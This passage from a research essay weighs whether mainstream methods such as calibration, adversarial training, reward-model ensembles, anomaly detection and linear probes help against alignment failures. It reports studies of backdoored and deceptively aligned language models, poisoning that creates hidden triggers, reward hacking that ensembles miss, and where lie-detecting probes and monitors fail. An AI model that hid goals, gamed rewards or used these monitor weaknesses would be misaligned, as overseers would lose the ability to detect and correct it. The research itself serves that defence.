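where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ is the correct one and $\hat{P}$ is the stated confidence. No real system achieves this exactly, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

The definition needs a correct $Y$. Suppose a system predicts whether people will approve of its work. It is 90% confident about each of 100 jobs, and people approve of 90 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated about approval. If 20 of those approvals were mistakes like the one with the claw, and all the rejections were deserved, the system did only 70 jobs as people wanted. Its confidence is then 20 points too high as a prediction of whether it did what people wanted, and no researcher could discover that from the approval data.

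A system can also be uncertain what people want because the data fit more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze game, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Every training reward fit both "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing", so the agent could have been perfectly calibrated about those rewards without detecting the ambiguity. Ideally, it would have kept both goals as possibilities and asked the researchers which one they meant.

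Researchers who study uncertainty already work on how to keep several hypotheses in mind and weigh them by the evidence, so the gap here is one of degree. The gap becomes one of principle when the labels themselves are wrong, because better calibration then only makes the system's confidence match the wrong labels more closely.

### Hidden goals and hidden triggers

The heat maps common in explainability research estimate how much each part of one input contributed to one output. A simple version takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a small change in that pixel would affect the output. Langosco and colleagues tried this on the CoinRun critic, and their maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The maps were a useful hint but didn't show where the agent would go when the coin was somewhere else. The researchers found that out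 by moving the coin and opening the wall.

Finding a hidden goal is harder, because a goal affects behaviour in situations that nobody has tried. One feared case is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves as its developers want because it expects them to change its goal if it doesn't. Casper (2023), in *EIS VIII*, repeats an extreme example from Christiano. A system might behave well until it sees the factors of an enormous number, then conclude that it is no longer in training and behave badly. No method of dividing credit among the parts of an ordinary input would reveal the trigger, because the input wouldn't contain it.

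Casper nevertheless thinks that mainstream researchers have been working on a very similar problem. They study trojans, also called backdoors, which attackers plant in a model so that it misbehaves when its input contains a trigger. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that lets an intruder into a building if they wear a particular piece of jewellery. In Casper's view, a developer debugging a finished model doesn't much care about its motives. Whether the model has a trojan or is deceptively aligned, the developer is looking for bad behaviour with a trigger that is hard to find during development, and probably for substantial internal machinery that produces it. Methods for detecting, reconstructing and removing trojans should therefore be useful against deceptive alignment.

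Attackers usually plant trojans by adding an obvious marker to some of the training pictures, while deception would not arise that way. Casper acknowledges this difference and cites a study in which researchers planted subtler trojans by relabelling pictures that naturally contained some object. Several detection methods failed to detect these. Casper and colleagues could still sometimes detect such trojans with tools that generate new pictures to show what a network responds to.

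Charlie Steiner raised further objections in a comment on the post. Someone looking for a trojan in a classifier can take each label in turn and search for a trigger that produces it, but there is no list of labels for deception. Some trojan detectors work because poisoned examples have unusual statistics, whereas deception is supposed to come from a system's normal reasoning. A deceptive system also might never switch suddenly, but might gradually gain power, helping people when that is the best way to manage them and harming them when it isn't. Casper agreed with much of this and added the point about gradual change to the post.

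More recent experiments support part of the comparison. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model's training data contains a small amount of bad behaviour. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck or what to do when bored on a road trip. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when it was about being bored on a fishing trip.

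Another experiment trained models on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and code that contained security flaws. When 20% of the mix was flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when it had to format its answers as Python code. For GPT-4.1, the rates were under 2.1% on standard questions and 31.2% with the Python format. In a related test, the researchers trained models on flawed code first and then on up to 10,000 good conversations. The models could then pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

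So a model can acquire a hidden trigger without anyone choosing one, which weakens the objection that trojans are too artificial to be informative. However, the researchers did choose the bad data, and nothing in the results suggests that the models were hiding their behaviour to avoid being changed. The models had probably just associated bad behaviour with certain contexts. Trojan research therefore differs in degree from the search for hidden goals where sudden triggers are concerned, but the two are much further apart on slow, strategic deception. Methods that explain only one output at a time differ from that search in kind, because they can't show what a model would do with a different input.

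### Which failures do current models show?

People who call competent pursuit of a wrong objective the central alignment failure may mean that it is the most dangerous kind or the most common. Langosco and colleagues give a reason to think it is more dangerous than a loss of skills. An agent that has lost its skills can only cause accidents, while one that has kept them can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states. This argument does not show how common the failure is in current models.

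Language models do produce examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, in which it had to ask the user for each value before answering. It also did well on problems with one unknown or three. But when given a problem with no unknowns, adding 6 and 2, it asked what 6 was and, once told, correctly answered 8. The model could do the arithmetic but had learned to always ask at least one question.

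Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure something similar on a larger scale. They gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini the same science, coding and safety questions at least 30 times each, and split the errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The models' errors came from both, but the share from variance grew as the models spent longer reasoning or acting. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

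If they are right, much of the danger comes from failures that ordinary engineering can reduce. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. For a model with a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, averaging 16 answers would cut the total error from 0.20 to 0.05, four-fifths of it from bias. But averaging is impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

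But *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that bias in this sense isn't the same as a wrong goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer because it is too weak to find the right one has a large bias but isn't pursuing a wrong goal. The critique also notes that variance can make up nearly all of the error when the total error is tiny, which wouldn't be reassuring if the model were pursuing a harmful goal almost perfectly. A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted that they had measured only one kind of coherence, the consistency of a model's errors across attempts, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The experiments are decent evidence that inconsistent errors are a large part of what goes wrong today, but they don't show how often current models pursue wrong goals or how often more capable ones will.

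### Specifications and values

Hägele and colleagues suggest splitting the bias again:

$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}+\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part is how far the model's behaviour departs from its training objective, and the CoinRun agent's failure belongs there. The second, $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$, is how far the training objective departs from what the developers intended. The researchers thought their own tasks had hardly any of it, so they couldn't estimate its size, but they worried it would come to dominate as models improved.

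The argument from different failures is strongest here. A system that made no errors relative to its training objective would still have all of its $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$, and it could even be worse off. If $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ is −2 and $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ is 3, the total bias is 1, and so is its square. Training the model to follow its objective perfectly removes the −2, and the squared bias rises to 9. This could happen, for example, if the model had previously not been capable enough to exploit a flaw in how people measured its success.

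Formal verification has this gap by construction, because even a flawless proof that a system meets its specification on every input in some set doesn't show that the specification was right. *When is misalignment just a bug*, by an engineer who helped invent the standard method for checking chip designs, gives a real example. A delivery robot that was standing still blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a road crossing. Nobody had written a rule against this because nobody had thought that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. In the engineer's experience, mistakes in specifications kill more projects and people than mistakes in implementing them.

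Verification in industry is broader than proof. Engineers also generate large numbers of situations, check how a system behaves in each and track what they haven't yet covered. This often reveals missing requirements, which they can then add. The engineer argues that most alignment failures seen today are enough like bugs for this process to find and fix them, but is much less confident about strategic deception. If testers of a self-driving car stop finding new bugs, either the remaining risk is acceptable or their tests no longer reach the situations where bugs remain. With a highly capable AI system, a third explanation is that the system has adapted to the tests. So the gap is one of principle for proofs but one of degree for the wider search for missing requirements, as long as the system isn't gaming the search.

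Fairness research has a similar structure. In credit scoring, for instance, the chosen statistic might be the approval rate among applicants who would repay, which has to be the same in every group. Suppose that there are two groups of 100 applicants, and that 80 people in group A would repay a loan but only 50 in group B. A system approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both groups, so it meets the requirement exactly:

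| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 72 | 45 |
| Would not repay, approved | 4 | 10 |
| Total approved | 76 | 55 |
| Share of approved who don't repay | 5% | 18% |

Yet someone in group A is much more likely to get a loan, and approved applicants in group B are more than three times as likely to default. People could reasonably object to either result and prefer a different statistic. A better training method can satisfy whichever statistic they choose, but it can't determine which one is right or whether applicants, lenders or regulators should decide. An AI system that serves millions of people who disagree raises the same questions on a larger scale.

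Equalizing a chosen statistic is therefore a different kind of problem from deciding whose values count. Not all fairness research is limited to the first problem, because some researchers study how the people affected by a system would choose between conflicting criteria. They are working on a small version of the alignment problem, and their work should be discounted less than a method that narrows a gap in error rates a little further.

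## Tests of robustness and uncertainty methods on misaligned models

Researchers can test the argument from different failures by applying a method developed for ordinary errors to a system with a wrong goal or a hidden bad behaviour, and checking whether the failure becomes rarer. If such methods transfer with little change, the original research deserves a small relevance discount, but if they work only after being rebuilt, more of the credit belongs to the later work.

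### Levels that expose a wrong goal

One of the clearest successes concerns goal misgeneralization. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested regret-based environment design, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its proponents had promoted it for making training more efficient and agents' skills more robust. In one test, a mouse must find cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so going to the corner earns almost the same reward as going to the cheese, much as going right did in CoinRun.

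Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, and each level is worth at most 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner gives up at most 0.01 on average, so a training run that ends within 0.01 of the best possible score could end with that mouse. Regret gives a stronger signal. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, it is

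$$G(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected reward. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret in exactly the levels that expose its wrong goal. In regret-based design, a second program searches for high-regret levels and the agent trains on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, it also scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of levels, including one where the cheese is never in the corner.

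Actual training only approximates this ideal. The baseline, domain randomization, drew levels at random from the fixed mix. With it, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods prevented this with only 1% of such levels, and some with less.

The results were worse in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests. One regret-based method did worse than the baseline there because it misjudged the best achievable reward, which it estimated from past attempts. When the researchers supplied the true maximum, the same method worked in all three of their games, even when only 0.001% of levels exposed the wrong goal. They calculated that maximum by solving each maze, but nobody can calculate it for most real tasks.

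The method also needs the reward to be correct in the rare levels, so it wouldn't help if people had mistakenly rewarded reaching the corner. If no training level exposed the wrong goal, the method worked only when the second program could edit levels to create ones that did. This result partly answers the worry that somebody has to think of moving the coin, since a program can search for such levels, but people still have to supply a game in which the coin can move.

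Methods for handling spurious correlations have the same limit. A classifier may learn to recognise water birds by the water behind them. Two standard remedies, Group DRO and JTT, put more weight on groups or examples that the classifier gets wrong, but both need some pictures of water birds on land. According to *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), both should fail when the correlation is complete, as it was in the original CoinRun training levels. The paper's own method learns several classifiers that fit the training labels but make different predictions on new, unlabelled pictures. It then uses a little extra information to choose which one to keep.

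The agent in *CoinRun* that went back for the coin also learned from unlabelled data in the new levels. Its developers, at the company Aligned AI, named the approach concept extrapolation and described goal misgeneralization as solvable. They demonstrated it on only one simplified game, which seems too little to support such a general conclusion.

### Adversarial training inside a language model

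Adversarial training of image classifiers changes the pixels of a picture. Latent adversarial training instead changes the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. If $f_\theta$ turns a prompt $x_i$ into internal activations and $g_\theta$ turns those into an answer, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta\sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the good answer and $\delta_i$ is a small change to the activations. In the targeted version, an attack program picks the $\delta_i$ that makes a particular bad answer most likely, and the developer trains the model to give the good answer anyway. The hope is that a model's internal activations represent ideas such as "be harmful" more directly than its input does, so one internal attack can stand in for many different prompts.

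Recent work tries to do this with far less data. Earlier projects used between 500 and 4,500 harmful examples and at least 150,000 harmless ones. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) describes training on 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mentions harm. The attack pushes the model towards a response that doesn't fit the desired trait, and training teaches the model to resist. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) takes a similar approach and traces the latent method to classical adversarial training by Goodfellow and colleagues (2015).

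The most detailed test on hidden behaviours is in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024). It used five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, so that each model gave harmful answers when its prompt contained a keyword. The team pretended not to know the keywords and had only a separate collection of harmful text to indicate what the bad behaviour might look like.

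Their baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. To rate the models' answers to prompts containing the keyword, they used a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. In one model, DPO alone raised the average score from −12.9 to −8.7, while DPO with latent attacks raised it to 2.7. In another, DPO hardly changed a score of −4.6, while adding latent attacks raised it to about zero. DPO strengthened one of the backdoors. Adding latent attacks lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point.

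The method also helped against jailbreaks, though those are mostly a misuse problem. On Llama 3 8B, one automated attack succeeded 14.3% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 3.3% after the researchers added adversarial training on the model's input representations and internal activations. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.9% to 61.3%.

These are good results for a method descended from research on image classifiers, and backdoors are the kind of failure that Casper compared with deceptive alignment. But all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers found the method hard to tune. They also knew roughly what bad behaviour they were looking for, while a developer worried about a hidden goal might not know what to look for.

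Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that planted behaviours can survive standard safety training. Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that latent training solves this problem, but that goes further than their evidence, since they tested different models. Another of their experiments suggests that latent training may partly suppress unwanted abilities without removing them. They trained models to forget hazardous knowledge, then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples of it. This retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when the forgetting method did not include latent attacks, and 59.9% when it did.

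An earlier version of latent adversarial training did not target a particular bad answer. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on a mix of desirable and undesirable text, planted eight backdoors in it, then tried to make it forget the undesirable text. Training the model against attacks on the fourth of its 32 layers worked at least as well as training it against attacks on the representation of the input.

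Working inside the model isn't always better, though. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) took a different approach to a similar aim by training a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as a hint about what the user believes. AugMix, the image-robustness method in Riedel and Deibel's database, also rewards consistent predictions across altered copies of a picture. Training language models for consistent outputs protected them better against jailbreaks than training for consistent activations, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The activation version's one advantage was that it hardly affected how often the model refused harmless requests.

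### Superhuman Go programs

Language models are still vulnerable to new attacks, though this might change as they become more capable. Go is a good place to check because the best programs play far better than people, their opponents can only make legal moves, and winning is a clear objective. It tests whether a very capable system can withstand another system trained to exploit it, which would matter for any model that supervises or grades other models. Go doesn't test alignment directly, because a program that loses is making a mistake rather than pursuing a wrong goal.

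In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to defend KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues had earlier trained an attacker that beat KataGo more than 97% of the time (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker lost to human amateurs, but it could trick KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. People could learn to use the same trick.

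KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, starting a small share of the program's practice games from hand-made positions that showed the attack. The defended program stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against it, then tried two more defences. They alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, and they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, in case KataGo's architecture was the cause of the weakness. The table gives the attackers' win rates. "Search" is the number of simulated continuations that the defender explores before each move, and 64 is enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

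| Defence | Defender's search | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Training the first attacker took 6% of the computing power used to train its victim, and training the third took less than 5%. Most of the successful attacks were variants of the earlier attack, with differences that hardly matter to a human player.

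More ability brought some robustness. When the defender from the nine rounds increased its search from 512 to 4,096, the separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4%. But other attackers still won often against much deeper search, so a developer couldn't rely on extra ability alone. Defending against a fixed attack was much easier than defending against one that adapts. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues suggested looking for ways to generate attacks with less computing power, including latent adversarial training.

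Standard adversarial training clearly fails here, but the failure is useful for alignment. A reward model that resists all known tricks may still be easy to exploit if the language model keeps adapting while the reward model stays fixed.

### Ensembles of reward models

That kind of exploitation is one form of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what people wanted. A common defence is to score each answer with several reward models, called an ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as still the main way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. Ensembles come from mainstream research, where Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), among others, showed that combining several networks can make predictions more robust.

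All the models learn from human preferences, so they tend to agree about answers like those in their training data. On unfamiliar answers, each model's score depends more on chance factors such as its random starting values. If the models disagree, at least some must be wrong.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this to penalize suspicious answers. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and gave an answer $a$ to a question $q$ the score

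$$R(q,a)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}R_i(q,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[R_i(q,a)\big]$$

Suppose four models give an answer 1 point and one mistakenly gives it 6. The mean is 2 and the variance is 4, so with $\lambda=0.5$ the answer scores 0. An answer to which all five models give 1.5 points still scores 1.5 and ranks higher, though it would have ranked lower on the mean alone. The researchers also tried taking the lowest of the five scores.

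In their experiments, a much larger reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the training data. In some runs, the team flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then had a language model write up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one the ensemble scored highest. Optimizing against a single reward model improved the answers at first, then made them worse. The answers didn't get worse with either of the cautious rules. Final quality was up to about 30% higher than with a single model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

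When the researchers instead trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the ensemble reduced reward hacking but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They trained most of their reward models on real human preferences and compared two kinds of ensemble. In the first, the members shared the same pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and differed only in their later training on preferences. For the second, they pretrained each member separately. On a summarization task, a larger reward model rated the chosen summary above the original model's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the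 first kind of ensemble and 90% with the second. Separate pretraining improved the result by a few points, but pretraining every member is expensive.

Some reward hacks survived even then. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of reward models, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long when the reward models scored general quality. When they scored factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The ensemble didn't flag these changes because all its members scored them highly.

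### Why shared errors defeat an ensemble

A proof from August 2026 explains why adding more reward models may not help. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, considered $J$ models, or judges, whose errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

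and, if the judges have no constant differences in how generously they score, their expected disagreement is

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

With five judges and $\sigma^2=1$, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

So the judges agree most when their average is least reliable, and a developer who treats agreement as a sign of safety would trust the ensemble in the last row the most.

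The judges' scores alone aren't enough to detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge scores lists 1 point too high, the scores are the same as if lists really were 1 point better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or problems with answers that a program can check.

Searching for high-scoring answers makes this worse. If a system picks the best-scoring of $K$ answers, then under the paper's assumptions the judges overrate its choice by at most about $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any constant offset, where $v$ describes the spread of the error in their average score. This limit grows with $K$. For 32 answers, it is about 1.2 if $v=0.2$ and 2.0 if $v=0.6$.

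Correlated errors are common in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 items to nine language models and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.391. The panel was worth only

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.18$$

independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to do this less than once.

Afrin and Shihab also ran a small test in which a weak language model attempted school mathematics problems 32 times each and five judges chose the best attempt. Averaging the five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one judge. None of the more sophisticated ways of combining them clearly beat the plain average. Even so, the average picked a correct answer for only 10% of the test problems, although the model had produced one for about 37%. These figures may not carry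 over to stronger systems, because the model's attempts were rarely correct.

A developer could still use disagreement to limit the more erratic kinds of reward hacking. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) extends the approach to agents in grid worlds and simulated control tasks, and reduces the reward for actions on which an ensemble disagrees. If the argument above is right, this should help much less when every member of the ensemble has learned the same mistake.

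### Flagging unfamiliar situations

A system that can't determine which goal is right could at least detect that its situation is unusual and leave the decision to a person. Mainstream researchers have long studied out-of-distribution detection and classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, applied this idea to supervising language models. They studied quirky models, which behaved differently under certain conditions that a supervisor might not know about. They trained detectors on the models' internal activations to flag cases that differed from the training cases. Some detectors distinguished the two kinds of cases very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers thought the technique might be good enough for low-stakes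 uses, but that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

Trinh and Nguyen (2024) ran the equivalent test on a wrong goal, again using CoinRun. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, they let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations and compared several rules for when it should ask. Help consistently improved the agent's performance, but under the rules based on its internal state, it asked only after it had already made a mistake.

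The likely reason is that the agent's internal state didn't seem to represent the coin. A person would find the level unfamiliar once the coin had moved, but the agent treated it as an ordinary level with an end to run to. As with an ensemble whose members share an error, nothing inside the system indicated that anything was wrong. This is a serious problem for using uncertainty methods against goal misgeneralization, because an agent is most likely to ignore whatever didn't matter to its reward during training. A late request might be acceptable in a video game, but not when the first mistake is irreversible.

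### Who did the adapting

The results fall into three rough groups, though ensembles appear in all of them because they work against some errors and not others.

| Result | Method and failure | Who applied or adapted it |
|---|---|---|
| Worked largely as it stood | Regret-based environment design on wrong goals in mazes | A university team that included Dennis, who introduced the method |
| Worked largely as it stood | Standard ensembles on reward hacking, in part | Coste and colleagues, at Cambridge and University College London |
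| Worked after adaptation | Latent adversarial training on planted backdoors | Sheshadri and colleagues, mostly from MATS, which trains alignment researchers |
| Worked after adaptation | Ensembles with separate pretraining, by a few points | Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google |
| Failed | Adversarial training of Go programs against new attackers | KataGo's developer, then Tseng and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit FAR.AI |
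| Failed | Ensembles on errors that all members share | Eisenstein and colleagues |
| Failed | Anomaly detectors that work on every task | Johnston and colleagues, mostly at EleutherAI, a research group |
| Failed | Requests for help before the first mistake, based on an agent's internal state | Trinh and Nguyen, at Berkeley |

Most of the contribution in the first group came from the original research. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the theory and the test games, but the training algorithms already existed. It is less clear that this earlier research was mainstream. Critch was one of Dennis's co-authors in 2020, the same year he gave out-of-distribution robustness 1/10 for helpfulness. The method's later success on wrong goals is some evidence that 1/10 is too low as a measure of relevance to alignment, though Critch was scoring a whole field for a different purpose.

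Credit for latent adversarial training is harder to divide. The idea of training against the worst small change and the search procedure that finds it both came from research on image classifiers. Researchers had also attacked the internal layers of vision models before. Sheshadri and colleagues added the targeting of particular bad behaviours, the choice of layers and the tests on backdoors. Nearly all their experiments ran on a single graphics processor, and no training run took more than 12 hours. They would have had to invent much more without the earlier research, but only their tests showed that this version worked on hidden behaviours.

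This is a real case of nearby work making alignment researchers more productive.

The successes also rely on a small number of fairly old ideas. Adversarial training in its classical form dates from 2015, the ensemble research that Coste and colleagues drew on from 2017, and regret-based environment design from 2020. None of these experiments depended on the kind of incremental gain that Liu and colleagues reported for image classifiers in 2025. Researchers probably chose the methods that looked most promising for alignment, so a larger share likely worked than would have if they had picked mainstream methods at random. The discount could therefore be small for the founding papers and very large for most of the papers that followed them.

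## Tests of explanation, fairness and verification methods on alignment problems

One of the simplest methods in explainability research has had some of the most thorough tests on alignment problems. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. A researcher runs the network on many labelled texts, records the activations $h$ at some layer, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

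$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

predicts the label. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If $h=(2,-1)$, $w=(1.5,0.5)$ and $b=-1$, the sum is 1.5 and $p$ is about 0.82. A real probe has thousands of weights but works in the same way. Mainstream researchers have used probes to find out whether networks represent things like grammar. Alignment researchers would like to know whether a model represents the fact that it is lying.

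### Can a probe detect a lie?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe on simple facts. They gave a model the same statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, and trained the probe to identify the instruction from the model's activations. They left out the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true.

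They then tested the probe on quite different material, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one, was above 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe also seemed to catch at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

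Other kinds of deception were harder to detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained the same kind of probe on a smaller model and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its average AUC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was clearly instructed to lie, but 0.374, which is worse than guessing, on a set of questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned. Separate probes trained on part of each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained the information, but a probe trained on one kind of lie often failed to detect it in other kinds.

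All these models lied because a prompt led them to. A model with a hidden goal would lie because of its training, and researchers who build such a model have to check that it is lying. A model trained to say the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat the sentence without believing anything, and in neither case is it lying. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with hidden beliefs and checked whether those beliefs showed up in other tasks. One model had learned to treat the user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine endings.

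The detectors did much worse on these models. The figures are median balanced accuracies, which average the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is again guessing:

| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier that uses answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

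A language model that read the suspects' written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in that reasoning. The AUC of both probes fell less, to 0.75. So the probes still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, and part of the drop came from setting the alarm thresholds using ordinary conversations.

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues got much better results in *Telling FIBS*, including on seven models of the kind Cooney and colleagues had built. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, about three-quarters of which they made by adding follow-up questions to existing datasets. In nearly every transcript, a reader could tell from the text alone whether the model had said something false.

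The researchers first used the probes to monitor AI agents, some of which had instructions to pursue a hidden side task while working on a legitimate one. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything it shouldn't have, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". On one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was bigger at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a large language model did. The probes also used far less compute.

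The test on hidden goals is closer to the central alignment problem. Two models can use the same words to deny having a particular goal when only one is lying, so a reader can't tell from the answers which one it is. The probe separated true from false denials with an AUC of at least 0.904 on five of eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last, which may not have believed that it had the goal.

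This is a success for a method from explainability research, but it has limits. The researchers had to name the goal they were asking about, so a probe of this kind can only check an existing suspicion. The model's own tendency to answer "yes" or "no" also worked about as well on the hidden-goal test, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. One model promoted a fictional cloud company only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers but only 2% of its false denials to free-tier users, so an auditor who tested the model only as a free-tier user would probably miss the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may, in a sense, not believe that it has the goal.

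Most of the team's probes were more complex than a single weighted sum. But on the larger models, a set of plain linear probes came within 0.05 of the best AUC for monitoring agents, except on one model, where they reached 0.89 and the best was 0.98. Much of the performance therefore probably comes from the labelled training data that researchers assembled and from a classifier that statisticians have used for decades.

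### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples of the thing it looks for, a sparse autoencoder learns without labels. It rewrites a network's activations as a combination of many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept a person would recognise, and alignment researchers have worked extensively on this tool. If it finds the concepts a model uses, its features should be good inputs to a probe.

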